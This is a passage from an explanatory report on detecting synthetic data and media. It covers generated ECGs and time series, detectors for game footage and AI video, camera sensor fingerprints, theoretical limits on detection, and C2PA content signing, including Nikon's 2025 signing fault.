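On one dataset, ECGs from a generator called SSSD closely matched the real ones in simple statistics such as average, range and variance, but their waves had different shapes. The classifiers identified them with 96% accuracy.

Doctors have found it hard to tell generated ECGs from real ones. *PPGFlowECG* (2025) describes a test in which five cardiologists judged 50 real and 50 generated ECGs. Their accuracy was close to chance overall, though one reached 65%. *Diffusion-based Conditional ECG Generation with Structured State Space Models* (2023) describes an earlier test in which a cardiologist marked five of 22 generated ECGs as synthetic, and also five of 22 real ones. A classifier may do better because it can be trained on thousands of labelled examples from one generator,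 while cardiologists are trained to recognise disease.

### Falling uncertainty

One way to detect generated series without training a classifier relies on how forecasting models generate data. Given a series, such a model assigns a probability to each possible next value. A program uses these probabilities to pick a value, adds it to the series and runs the model again.

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Detecting Large Model-Generated Time Series*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop steadily removes randomness. Programs usually favour the more probable values because that makes forecasts more accurate, so the chosen values scatter less than the model predicted. With these values as input, the model predicts less scatter for the next value, and the program narrows it again.

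Suppose, for simplicity, that the model expects the next value to vary as much as the last one did, and that the program's choices have only 95% of the predicted variance. After *k* steps the variance is

0.95ᵏ σ²,

where σ² is the variance at the start. A simulated thermometer that began with random noise of 0.5 °C would have noise of only about 0.1 °C after 64 readings. A real thermometer's noise doesn't shrink in this way.

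Hou and colleagues prove a general version of this for a perfect forecasting model, under assumptions about the noise. Existing models only approximate a perfect one, but in tests over 1,024 steps their predicted uncertainty fell towards zero for generated series and stayed fairly steady for real ones.

Their detector feeds a suspect series into a forecasting model and measures how spread out each forecast is. The best-performing version uses entropy,

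E = −Σ P(x) log P(x),

where *P*(*x*) is the forecast probability of the value *x*, and the sum covers values near the forecast's average. A forecast spread evenly over 20 values has an entropy of 3.0 (using natural logarithms), and one spread over five has 1.6. The score is the average entropy over the last quarter of the series, or 16 forecasts for a series of 64 values. A low score suggests that a model generated the series.

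The score measures how low the uncertainty is, not whether it has fallen, so a genuine recording that is naturally regular could look generated.

The main test used Chronos, a forecasting model, both to generate the series and to score them. It covered 32 datasets from fields such as energy, finance and transport. On the 12 that Chronos had seen in training, the detector caught an average of 44.7% of generated series at a 1% false positive rate. On the other 20, it caught an average of 28.6%. Results varied widely between datasets. The detector caught 82% of generated series in a temperature dataset but only 4% in one of hourly electricity use.

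The method still did better than ten detectors adapted from text, including Binoculars, which several of the web studies used. In a test on series of 24 values, Binoculars did little better than guessing. Text detectors depend on some words being much more probable than others, but 25.1 °C and 25.2 °C are almost equally likely as the next reading, so the exact value is little evidence of whether the reading was generated. The uncertainty method also did worse on these short series, catching 26% and 20% of the generated series in the two groups of datasets.

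Soi and colleagues object that the method requires access to the generator, which an investigator often lacks. The main test does require this access, but Hou and colleagues also tried series from two other forecasting models, Timer and Time-MoE. These models don't supply the probabilities that the score needs, so another model supplied them. On nine datasets, the detector caught 28% to 37% of Timer's series and 32% to 56% of Time-MoE's, so it doesn't always need the exact model that produced the data.

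The reduction in randomness probably occurs only when a generator builds a series from its own earlier output. Many generators produce all the values together, so they have no loop to cause it. A forger could also stop the generator from favouring probable values. This would make its forecasts worse, but a forger needs a believable series, not an accurate forecast.

### Reconstruction error

The second detection idea is for diffusion models, which produce a whole series at once. During training, a program adds random noise to real examples, and the model learns to remove it. To generate data, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a realistic series remains.

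A detector can run this process in both directions. It first works backwards from the suspect series to the noise from which the model might have produced it, then has the model remove that noise again. If *x* is the original series and R(*x*) the rebuilt one, the reconstruction error at each point is

d(x) = (x − R(x))².

The model should reconstruct a series it generated almost unchanged, because it has learned a path that leads to that series. A real recording lies off that path, so its reconstruction error is larger. A simple classifier uses these errors to decide whether a series is generated. The backward step is only approximate, so the errors for generated and recorded series overlap a little even when the detector has the right model.

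Soi and colleagues adapted this method from images to time series and compared it with an ordinary classifier that learned directly from the values. They used four diffusion generators and ten datasets, including weather, electricity, road traffic, share prices and brain scans. They treated SSSD, the oldest generator, as the known one. The reconstruction detector used SSSD to rebuild each series, and the classifier trained on SSSD's output and real data. They used the other three generators only in the test.

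The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of generated series caught with the share of flags that are correct. The reconstruction method scored 91.9 out of 100 on SSSD's output but 64.9 on the unfamiliar generators, where the ordinary classifier scored 79.2. Flagging every series as generated would score 66.7 on a test in which half of them are.

The gap is wider when false alarms have to be rare.

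| Generator | Reconstruction, average | Classifier, 32 values | Classifier, 64 values | Classifier, 128 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSSD (known) | 88% | 99.8% | 98.6% | 100% |
| WaveStitch | 4% | 99% | 82% | 73% |
| TSDiff | 0% | 77% | 86% | 53% |
| Diffusion-TS | 0% | 20% | 16% | 10% |

*Share of generated series caught at a 1% false positive rate, by length of series.*

### Why the image method fails here

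The reconstruction method works on images partly because large, general image generators exist. A model such as Stable Diffusion was trained on such a wide range of pictures that it can rebuild many pictures from other generators fairly well. Soi and colleagues say there is no equivalent for time series. Each available diffusion model was trained on a narrow kind of data and removes noise in its own way.

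When SSSD reconstructs a series generated by TSDiff, it shifts the series towards what SSSD itself would have generated, so the reconstruction error is about as large as for a real recording. The method in effect measures how far a series is from SSSD's output, and another generator's output can be just as far from it as a real recording.

An ordinary classifier avoids this problem because it can learn traces common to several generators' output. It is unclear what those traces are, but they seem harder to find in longer series, since at 128 values the classifier still recognised SSSD's output but caught fewer series from the other generators.

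The signs of generation are also fainter in more realistic data. Diffusion-TS produced the most realistic data and was the hardest to detect. For series of 128 values, the classifier gave its output lower suspicion scores, on average, than genuine recordings. WaveStitch is newer but was much easier to detect, so the difficulty depends more on a generator's quality than on its age.

Changing the classifier helps with some generators. Soi and colleagues tested two other classifiers, and at a 1% false positive rate all three caught 57% to 58% of series from the unfamiliar generators. But one of the alternatives, InceptionTime, caught 31% of the Diffusion-TS series, twice as many as the main classifier. Using several classifiers together might catch more generated series, but would also produce more false alarms.

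A more serious limitation is that the researchers tested each classifier on the same dataset that its real training data came from. They have not tested whether a detector trained on electricity data would work on weather data. Anyone checking a file of earthquake readings would probably need similar readings already known to be genuine.

### How often would a flag be right?

Most of a classifier's flags can be wrong when generated data is rare. Suppose a repository holds a million series and 1% of them, or 10,000, are generated. A classifier that catches 57.2% of generated series at a 1% false positive rate will flag 5,720 generated series and 9,900 genuine ones, so only 37% of its flags are correct. It also misses 4,280 generated series. If 0.1% are generated, it flags 572 generated series and 9,990 genuine ones, so about 5% of its flags are correct.

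| Detector and test | Generated series caught | Correct flags if 1% are generated | Correct flags if 0.1% are generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, known generator | 99.5% | 50% | 9% |
| Classifier, three unfamiliar generators | 57.2% | 37% | 5% |
| Uncertainty method, unfamiliar datasets | 28.6% | 22% | 3% |
| Classifier, Diffusion-TS only | 15.2% | 13% | 1.5% |
| Reconstruction, three unfamiliar generators | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

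*All at a 1% false positive rate. The tests used different datasets, so the rows are not a strict ranking.*

In the last row, a flag is almost no evidence that a series is generated, because the detector flags generated and genuine series at nearly the same rate. The first row shows that catching more generated series is not enough to make flags reliable. A classifier that catches 57.2% of generated series would need a false positive rate of about 0.06% for nine in ten of its flags to be correct. Neither study reports how many generated series its detectors catch at a false positive rate that low.

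Judging a whole file instead of a short stretch could help, just as judging whole websites improved the detection of AI text. A year of half-hourly readings contains 136 separate stretches of 128 values. Suppose a developer tests ten stretches and flags the file only if at least three look generated. If the errors were independent, the false positive rate would fall from 1% to about 0.01%, and the detection rate would rise from 57% to 98%.

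However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. A genuine sensor with an odd noise pattern may trigger the detector repeatedly, and a generator that leaves few traces in one stretch probably leaves few in the next. Even if the errors were independent, the same rule would catch only 18% of files generated by Diffusion-TS, because the detector has only a 15% chance of catching each stretch.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the classifier's result is used. A developer with plenty of data could delete every flagged series and lose little more than 1% of the genuine ones. That loss might matter if most of the genuine series deleted were unusual recordings, such as those of rare heart conditions. An investigator who accused every flagged laboratory of fraud would do much more harm.

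### Simulators, edited recordings and forgers

The detection tests by Soi and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues covered only series from generative models, not output from physics simulators. A detector trained on diffusion models might miss simulator output, because there is no reason to expect a simulator to leave the same traces. Simulated data may show other traces, such as too little measurement noise.

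Combining a simulator with a generative model can remove some of the clues that data was generated. *SimGANs* (2020) shows a heartbeat from a generator trained without a heartbeat simulator that is too smooth and lacks one of the usual waves. When the researchers used knowledge from a simulator in training, the generator produced a heartbeat with all the waves and realistic noise.

The tests also left out recordings that are only partly false. Shuai and colleagues used models to fill in the middle ten seconds of a 30-second sleep recording, and to alter a real ECG to fit a different medical report. A detector that classifies the whole sleep recording would receive data that is two-thirds genuine. *ECGGuard* (2026) points out that even minor changes to an ECG, if structured, can mislead the models that classify it.

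A forger who can run the detector can simply generate several series and keep one that passes. Against a detector that catches 57.2%, this takes 2.3 attempts on average. Soi and colleagues have published their code, as researchers usually do, and a forger could use it this way.

Forgers could also train a generator to fool a detector. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are trained this way. One network generates data while another learns to tell it from real data, and each improves in response to the other. In theory, the second network eventually does no better than chance.

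Generated data that fools one classifier may not fool another. Di Martino and Delmastro tested three GANs that had each been trained against a classifier to produce ECGs, and newly trained classifiers still identified the generated ECGs with 95% to 99% accuracy. A developer could therefore gain some protection by keeping a detector private and retraining it often. But the new classifiers had learned from labelled examples of each GAN's output, and a developer would not have such examples from an unknown forger.

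## Why is a realistic simulation hard to tell from a recording?

Only faint clues separate a realistic simulation from a recording. People look for visible flaws, which blur and low resolution can hide. Automatic detectors rely on finer traces in the pixels, but a game engine (the software that draws a video game's scenes) doesn't leave the same traces as a generative model, and social-media compression removes many traces of either kind. Fact-checkers usually expose simulated clips with evidence from outside the picture, such as an older copy that its maker had labelled as a game.

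### Game footage presented as war footage

On 1 March 2026, a day after the US and Israel began striking Iran, someone posted a clip on X and said it showed an American warship shooting down an Iranian fighter jet. The clip came from War Thunder, an online combat game. The post had 7.3 million views when PCGamesN published *Viral Iran conflict footage is actually just gameplay from War Thunder*. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, shared the clip with the words "Bye bye" and later deleted his post, according to PC Gamer's *A War Thunder clip shared on social media as footage*.

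The evidence against the clip did not depend on how realistic it looked. The news agency AFP identified the ship as the USS Tennessee, a battleship from the 1910s that left service in 1947. The supposed Iranian jet looked like a Messerschmitt Me 163 Komet, which Nazi Germany flew in the Second World War. A spokesman for Gaijin Entertainment, the developer of War Thunder, told AFP that the clip looked like footage from the game. X users had also added a note to the post, pointing out that no Iranian aircraft had attacked a US ship of that type during the conflict.

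An older copy can settle a disagreement about what a clip shows. On 28 February, an X account shared a clip of two jets dodging anti-aircraft fire over a city. Notes on X attributed it to the game War Thunder. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Fighter Jets Involved In Real Dogfight* (2026) reports that Google's chatbot Gemini gave DCS World as the almost certain source. Both were apparently wrong. PC Gamer's *Once again, Arma 3 gameplay is being passed around as real combat* (2026) reports that the watchdog PressProgress found a virtually identical video from December 2024 on a South Korean YouTube channel for the game Arma 3. The channel had clearly marked the video as a game, so the clip lost its label in copying, much as the NORAD scenario did in 1979.

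An upload date earlier than the claimed event is also strong evidence that a clip doesn't show that event. In April, an X post claimed that a clip of a jet failing to escape a missile showed the loss of an American F-15 that day. AFP's *Clip shows video game simulation, not US warplane downed in Iran* (2026) traced the clip to channels that had posted it five weeks earlier and described it as gameplay. *Fake Video Does NOT Show Actual Images of Iran Shooting Down U.S* (Payne, 2026) reports that an online detection tool rated the clip 88.5% likely to be AI-generated. If the clip came from a game, the tool correctly flagged it as synthetic but misidentified how it was made.

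Game footage has been passed off as real in other cases too. AAP's *Video game footage passed off as Iran-Israel conflict* describes clips from June 2025, including one that a reverse image search traced to a 2022 Arma 3 video. In September 2026, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Indian Air Force MiG-29 Crashing And Ejecting Pilot* identified a supposed runway crash as another War Thunder clip.

Bohemia Interactive, the maker of Arma 3, has published a list of signs that a war clip is fake, which PC Gamer reproduces. Fake clips tend to be dark, blurry and silent, with few moving people and sometimes a visible ammunition counter. Their makers often film a computer screen and shake the camera. But genuine war footage can also be dark, shaky and blurry, and anyone can crop out an ammunition counter. Blurring a clip probably also makes it harder for a developer's filter to recognise it as game footage.

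### How well people do

In experiments, people distinguish most kinds of synthetic video from real footage only slightly better than chance. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (Nakajima, 2026) surveyed 9,341 adults in six countries, who each watched 12 clips of robots and judged whether the footage was real or computer-generated. Without added information, viewers judged 74.8% of authentic clips correctly but only 36.5% of computer-generated ones.

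Viewers scored high on authentic clips partly because they tended to answer "real". They also called 63.5% of the computer-generated clips real, only 11.3 percentage points below the rate for authentic clips.

Other participants saw the clips with a disclosure, a text that stated whether a clip was computer-generated and pointed out visual clues. Disclosures raised overall accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, and the improvement was 7.2 points larger for computer-generated clips than for authentic ones. Judging from these figures, viewers still misjudged roughly half of the computer-generated clips. The effect is small for a text that gave the answer, perhaps because some participants did not read it. At the end of the survey, everyone watched clips without disclosures. Those who had seen disclosures earlier recognised computer-generated clips 3.1 points more often than the others, so they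 had apparently learned some of what to look for.

Nakajima also asked viewers whether a person was controlling the robot remotely. Those who saw no disclosures were right 52.4% of the time, close to guessing. A genuine recording of a remotely controlled robot can still mislead viewers about what the robot can do by itself.

In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 silent clips to 87 people with no professional experience of AI, graphics or video production. Half the clips were real. The rest were made by generating a clip from a written description, animating a still image, or extending a real video beyond its original frame. Participants correctly identified 64% of the real clips, 43% of those made from text, and 79% of the animated stills.

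The subject of the clip also affected the result. Participants recognised real footage of natural scenery as real only about 48% of the time. The researchers describe a general bias towards assuming clips are synthetic, but judging by their averages, participants answered "AI-generated" slightly less than half the time. The bias seems limited to certain subjects. Each technique contributed only six clips, so a few unusual ones could have changed the results.

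Expertise did not help in a small test reported in *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026). In the test, 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists judged whether 22 clips were real or fake. The undergraduates were right 55.0% of the time and the specialists 52.1%. Someone who called every clip fake would have been right 54.5% of the time.

| Test | Recordings called real | Synthetic clips called real | Difference |
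|---|---|---|---|
| Nakajima, no disclosures | 74.8% | 63.5% | 11.3 points |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, clips made from text | 64% | 57% | 7 points |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, extended videos | 64% | 51% | 13 points |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, animated stills | 64% | 21% | 43 points |
| Liu and colleagues | 66.9% | 55.5% | 11.4 points |

None of these tests used game footage. Even the robot clips that Nakajima calls computer-generated were made by a generative model that animated still images. The tests therefore do not show how often people would recognise a clip from War Thunder, although the clip's millions of views suggest that many viewers did not look closely.

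### A detector that missed game footage

A detector can recognise video from unfamiliar generative models and still miss video from a game. In *Human Action CLIPs*, Bohacek and Farid (2024) built a detector for AI-generated clips of people moving. It used CLIP, a program trained on pictures and captions, to turn each frame into a list of numbers representing its content. A simple classifier was trained to distinguish the lists for real frames from those for frames made by seven video generators. The detector flagged a clip if the classifier labelled most of its frames as fake.

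This detector was 96.9% accurate on the generators in its training data. When the researchers left one generator out of the training data, accuracy on that generator's clips and real ones was still between 91.9% and 96.7%. The detector also detected 97.1% of clips without people from two generators, one of which was not in its training data, but only 39.1% of 100 clips from a collection made with the game Grand Theft Auto V.

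Bohacek and Farid suggest that generative models may leave traces because they convert text into pictures using internal representations similar to CLIP's. A game engine instead stores a scene as shapes, surfaces and lights, and calculates the colour of each pixel from them. If the detector learned to recognise traces of the text-to-picture step, it would find none in a game clip. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they do not fully understand what their detector responds to.

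They also tried a method that needs no labelled examples. It compares each frame with two phrases, such as "authentic image" and "AI-generated image", and picks the closer one. Results on the game clips ranged from 15% when a program called JinaCLIP made the comparison to 100% when one called SigLIP did.

SigLIP's perfect score on the game clips is less impressive than it seems, because a program that called nearly everything fake would also recognise every one of them. On the main test of real and AI-generated clips, SigLIP's accuracy was between 46.6% and 49.2%, which is slightly worse than guessing and about what such a program would get. The classifier trained on CLIP's numbers had a similar problem with webcam recordings, wrongly flagging about 85% of 100 genuine ones, more than twice its rate for game footage.

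Newer tests have covered many more generators. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 33 detectors on clips from 31 generative models. It measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random synthetic clip a higher score than a random genuine one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

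The training clips came by default from one generator, Open-Sora. The X3D detector scored 1.00 on Open-Sora's clips and averaged 0.84 over 20 sets of clips from open-source generators, but scored only 0.64 on clips from Wan 2.1. Detectors of generated time series also do worse on unfamiliar generators. Neither this benchmark nor the one in *Reality Perception Gap* includes game footage, so the 2024 test of 100 clips is still the most direct measurement here. A detector trained on game footage might do much better.

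### What reposting does to the traces

Platforms usually re-encode uploaded videos to make the files smaller, which discards some of the fine detail that viewers hardly notice. Many detectors rely on that detail because generative models leave faint patterns in it.

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 10,000 clips to measure the effect. About 70% are AI-generated or AI-edited, and the rest are real. Many show crime, disasters, surveillance or war. The researchers measured how six platforms, including TikTok, WhatsApp and X, had compressed real uploads, then put each clip through 1, 5, 10 or 20 rounds of simulated compression.

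At a false positive rate of 1%, none of 18 existing detectors caught more than 15% of the fakes. The best, WaveRep, caught 14.1%.

| Detector | AUROC before compression | AUROC after repeated compression | Fakes caught at 1% false positives, whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | 0.93 | about 0.5 | 14.1% |
| Skyra-RL | 0.63 | about 0.57 | 11.4% |
| D3 | about 0.69 | about 0.69 | 1.3% |

WaveRep looks for fine patterns in the pixels. It did well on the original clips, but its performance fell almost to chance within five rounds of compression. Its 14.1% probably comes mostly from the 40% of clips that were compressed only once.

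Skyra-RL uses a language model to examine the video and explain its verdict. Compression affected it much less, but its performance had already dropped from 0.74 on the benchmark by Ma and colleagues to 0.63 on the new clips before compression. D3 measures how the content changes from frame to frame. Compression hardly affected it, but it gave high scores to so many real clips that it isn't useful when false alarms have to be rare.

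Liu and colleagues also included real clips with ordinary camera faults. A lens may shift back and forth before it focuses, or leave coloured fringes around bright edges. Many cameras read an image line by line, which makes fast-moving objects lean. Dim light produces grain. At its standard setting, D3's false positive rate was 39 percentage points higher on these clips than on other real ones. The faults disturb the same frame-to-frame changes that the detector uses to recognise generated video.

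Detectors that reason about a clip's content made the opposite mistake on subjects such as war and crime. One of them, Ivy-xDetector, caught fakes showing surveillance footage, war, crime, accidents or disasters at only about a third of its rate for other fakes. Newsrooms especially need to check such clips, and would have the most trouble with them. Flaws in these fakes seem less suspicious because real footage of such events is often chaotic and poor in quality.

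The exact rates may differ for clips collected from social media, because the compression was simulated and platforms may change their settings. But the comparison used the same clips before and after compression, so compression clearly caused WaveRep's failure.

### Camera fingerprints

An investigator can look for signs that a particular camera took the picture, instead of signs that it was generated. A camera's sensor has millions of pixels, and small differences in manufacture make some respond slightly more strongly to light than others. In *Digital Camera Identification from Sensor Pattern Noise*, Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan (2006) showed how to use these differences as a fingerprint, and tested the method on about 320 photos from nine cameras.

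In simplified form, the value of each pixel is

image = scene + scene × pattern + noise.

The pattern stays the same from photo to photo, but the noise changes. A pixel with a pattern value of 0.005, for example, records a brightness of 100.5 where an average pixel would record 100.

To extract the fingerprint, software smooths each photo to estimate the scene and subtracts this estimate from the original. The remainder is mostly noise, with a weak trace of the pattern. Averaging the remainders of many photos from the same camera cancels much of the noise and leaves an estimate of the pattern. The investigator then measures the correlation between this pattern estimate and the questioned photo's remainder. Correlation is 1 if two patterns match perfectly and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

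The correlation is small even for the right camera. Suppose the pattern typically changes a pixel by 0.5 and the noise by 5. Averaging 50 photos reduces the noise in the estimate to about 0.7. The expected correlation with a new photo from the same camera is only about 0.06. But for a photo from a different camera with a million pixels, the correlation typically differs from zero by only 0.001, so the correlation for the right camera is nearly 60 times as large.

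Compression removes fine detail, including some of the pattern, so it weakens the match. If compression removed nine tenths of the pattern and left the noise unchanged, the correlation in this example would fall to about 0.006. That is still six times the typical chance value in a photo with a million pixels. In a 640 by 360 pixel video frame, chance correlations are about twice as large, so the match would be only about three times the typical value. An investigator could combine many frames, but compression also makes neighbouring frames share errors, which limits the benefit. Cropping and image stabilisation also make matching harder, because the software has to line up the two patterns pixel by pixel.

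The method also needs a reference, either the camera itself or photos known to come from it. A developer who crawls the web seldom has one, but could compare the remainders of several photos to see whether they share a camera. In the example above, two uncompressed photos from one camera would have a correlation of about 0.01, ten times the chance value. But an isolated photo without a matching fingerprint could be synthetic, heavily compressed or from an unknown camera.

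If a photographer has posted many photos online, a forger can estimate the camera's fingerprint from them, just as an investigator would. The forger then adjusts each pixel of a synthetic image according to that pattern, and the image may pass as the photographer's work. The estimate still contains some noise from the posted photos, so an investigator who has them might notice that the forged image resembles them too closely.

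Someone who films a computer screen gets a genuine camera fingerprint without having to forge one. If they point a phone at a monitor showing the video game Arma 3, every frame of the recording carries the phone's own pattern. A perfect test would correctly show that the phone recorded the video, but not that there was a battle in front of it.

### A limit on any detector

Better detectors may recover some of the lost accuracy, but any detector that relies on content alone has a mathematical limit on its accuracy. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) derived this limit for text in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, and the same reasoning applies to video or sensor readings.

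The limit on detection depends on the total variation distance, *T*, between real and synthetic data. This is the largest difference any test could achieve between its true and false positive rates. *T* ranges from 0, when real and synthetic data are statistically identical, to 1, when a perfect test is possible.

For example, suppose 60% of real clips and 50% of synthetic ones contain motion blur, and they don't differ in any other way. The best test flags clips without blur. It catches 50% of synthetic clips and wrongly flags 40% of real ones, so *T* is 0.1.

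By definition, a detector's true positive rate can never exceed its false positive rate plus *T*. AUROC is the area under a graph of the true positive rate against the false positive rate, drawn in a square with sides of length 1. The definition of *T* rules out a triangle in the upper left corner with an area of (1 − *T*)²/2. The largest possible AUROC is therefore

1 − (1 − T)²/2 = 1/2 + T − T²/2.

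| Distance *T* | Highest possible AUROC | Most synthetic items caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

Using the formula in reverse gives a rough idea of how close current video is to this limit. WaveRep's AUROC of 0.93 on uncompressed clips requires a *T* of at least about 0.63, so the generated clips still contained plenty of evidence. After repeated compression, D3's score of 0.69 requires a *T* of only about 0.21. The true distance could be larger, because a future detector might find differences that D3 misses.

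Compressing real and synthetic clips in the same way can reduce *T* but never increase it, because an investigator with the originals could compress them and run any test that works on the compressed clips. A better detector can use more of the evidence that survives compression, but it can't recover what compression has removed.

The theorem gives the limit on detection for each value of *T*, but it doesn't imply that detection will become impossible. Nobody can measure *T* directly for something as complicated as video. Generators have tended to become more realistic, which would reduce *T*, but they could still differ from real data in some small, consistent way.

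### Many clips from one source

A small difference between real and synthetic data can be enough to tell them apart if a detector has many items to examine. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty et al., 2023) shows that if the distance between real and synthetic data is more than zero for a single sample, it grows towards 1, its maximum, as the detector receives more independent samples from the same source.

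In the motion blur example, suppose an account has posted 100 clips, either all real or all synthetic. About 60 would have blur if the clips were real, and about 50 if they were synthetic. These counts vary by about five either way, so they overlap much less than the results for single clips.

| Clips from one source | AUROC | Synthetic sources caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1% |
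| 100 | 0.92 | 38% |
| 500 | 0.999 | 99% |

*Calculated for a single difference, with blur in 60% of real clips and 50% of synthetic ones.*

He and colleagues used this when they judged 15 pages of a website together. The argument is harder to apply to video, because the clips have to come from one source and the investigator has to know that they do. An account that mixes recordings with game footage breaks the first condition, and someone who posts each clip from a new account breaks the second.

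The clips also have to be reasonably independent, as do stretches of one sensor's data. The 240 frames of a ten-second video share the same scene, camera and compression, so they provide far less evidence than 240 separate clips. A single viral clip therefore gives an investigator little evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues also considered dependent samples and found that detection remains possible but requires more of them.

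### Evidence from outside the clip

The limit applies to a detector that examines only the content. It takes a different form for an investigator who can also consult other evidence, because *T* then measures the difference between whole sets of evidence. A game clip and a recording might look identical but have completely different histories.

Suppose investigators can find an older copy for 60% of game clips presented as news, but also mistakenly seem to find one for 1% of genuine news clips because some websites display the wrong date. Even if the pictures contain no useful clues, *T* is then at least 0.59, and the limit on AUROC rises from 0.5 to at least 0.92. Searching for older copies catches 60% of the game clips at a false positive rate of 1%, which is more than four times the share of fakes that WaveRep caught in the benchmark, although these numbers are only illustrative.

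Outside evidence can also disprove a clip's caption without showing how the clip was made. The Arma 3 clip was posted in December 2024, so investigators could have rejected the claim that it showed an attack in February 2026 even without knowing that it came from a game.

Failing to find an older copy of a video proves much less than finding one, because someone can play a new battle in War Thunder, record it and post it the same afternoon. A fact-checker would then need other evidence, such as a satellite image of the place, a second video from a different angle, or a signature that the camera created when it captured the scene.

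## Can proof of origin replace detection?

Proof of origin cannot replace detection on the open web, because few files carry it and a file without a signature may be genuine or fake. Proof of origin works better where one organisation controls every device, as a weather service does with its own thermometers. Even there, a signature can show which thermometer a reading came from, but not whether someone had warmed the air around that thermometer.

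### How a camera signs a photograph

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes an open standard for recording where a file came from and what happened to it. In October 2023, Leica sold the first consumer camera to support it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Nikon, Sony and Canon have since added it to some of their cameras.

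A camera needs a pair of linked numbers, called keys, before it can sign anything. The private key stays secret, ideally in a part of the hardware that can use it but never release it. Anyone may know the public key. The camera also needs a certificate, a signed statement in which an outside authority confirms whose public key it is. C2PA keeps a list of authorities it trusts. According to C2PA (2025), the certificate also records how well the product met C2PA's security requirements.

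When someone takes a photo, the camera does four things:

1. It computes a hash of the image data, which would change if anyone altered a pixel.
2. It puts the hash in a list of statements called assertions, along with details such as the camera model and the location.
3. It refers to these assertions in a short record called a claim, and signs the claim with the private key.
4. It embeds the assertions, claim and signature in the image file. Together they form the *manifest*.

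Signing is a calculation that requires the private key, but anyone can check the result with the public key. In RSA, a long-established method, the public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key is a third number, *d*. The signature for a hash *h* is

s = hᵈ mod n,

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. To check it, software computes sᵉ mod n, which should equal the hash. For example, if *n* is 33, *e* is 3 and *d* is 7, a hash of 4 has the signature 16, because 4⁷ is 16,384 and leaves a remainder of 16. The check gives 16³, or 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. Anyone could work out *d* here by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. In real use *n* has more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to split such a number with existing computers.

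Editing the photo changes its hash, so the first signature no longer matches the picture. Editing software that supports the standard therefore adds a new manifest, which lists the edits and records the original as a "parent". If the photo passes through a program that doesn't support the standard, the history has a gap. Someone can still sign the file afterwards, but viewers have to rely on that later signer.

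A trusted timestamp can show that a file existed by a certain time. An outside service signs the file's hash together with the current time. This signed time is better evidence than the time in the manifest, which comes from the camera's own clock. Canon warns that the time its cameras record may not match the actual time of capture.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the private key signed the claim, and that the data it covers has not changed since. The signature may not cover the whole file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises the standard for allowing an "exclusion range", where bits can change without breaking the signature.

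People usually also infer from a signature that this device captured this picture. That inference is sound only if the device's software signs nothing except what its sensor has just recorded. A viewer needs other evidence to infer that the scene was real or the caption accurate. C2PA acknowledges that its credentials are not a judgment on whether the information in them is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) states that trust in the content depends on how far "the consumer trusts the signer".

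If someone uses a C2PA camera to film a monitor showing Arma 3, the video will have a valid signature and a genuine sensor fingerprint. Sony's paid Camera Verify service partly addresses this by checking that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*. This check should expose a flat monitor, but not a scale model or a staged scene, since those are three-dimensional too.

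Signing would not have prevented the suspected heating of the Paris thermometer either, because the instrument would have signed the false readings too. But if the two spikes had carried valid signatures from the thermometer, investigators could have largely ruled out a later edit to the database. Signatures made inside the Chernobyl detectors would also have helped investigators distinguish interference at the detector from a later edit. The false warship positions would have been harder to create if each ship had to sign its messages, because the forger would have needed the ships' private keys.

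An old signed reading still has a valid signature when someone replays it. The device can include a counter in the data it signs so that the receiver can reject any reading whose number it has already seen.

### A camera that signed someone else's picture

Nikon (2025) added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025 and said it let users prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera. Eight days later, Nikon confirmed a fault. It suspended the service on 5 September, according to a notice quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025).

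News reports then said that Nikon was revoking its certificates, and an email Nikon sent later that month to customers registered for the service supports this. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces the email. In it, Nikon said that all certificates issued between the launch and the suspension "will be invalidated" and that the credentials on the resulting images could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Nikon called the fault a "technical issue" in the recording function but did not describe it.

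Adam Horshack, the photographer who discovered the fault, had described it publicly. The camera can combine several exposures into one picture, and it signed the combined picture even if part of it came from another camera. Horshack later made the camera sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. The signature was mathematically correct, although the camera had never photographed the scene. Heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out that he did not have to break the cryptography.

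Revoking the certificates did not immediately solve the problem. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that a camera with a certificate could keep signing images until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service. The available verification tools also checked for revoked certificates only if the user turned that check on, so by default they still accepted Horshack's images. The images failed when he turned on the check.

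Genuine photographs also lost their proof of origin. When a thief steals a key on a known date, trusted timestamps can protect signatures made before the theft. But Nikon's signing function had the fault from its first day, so timestamps could not protect any of its signatures. What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost* lists the changes in the later firmware version 2.01, and the list does not mention the signing function.

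### Marking synthetic content instead

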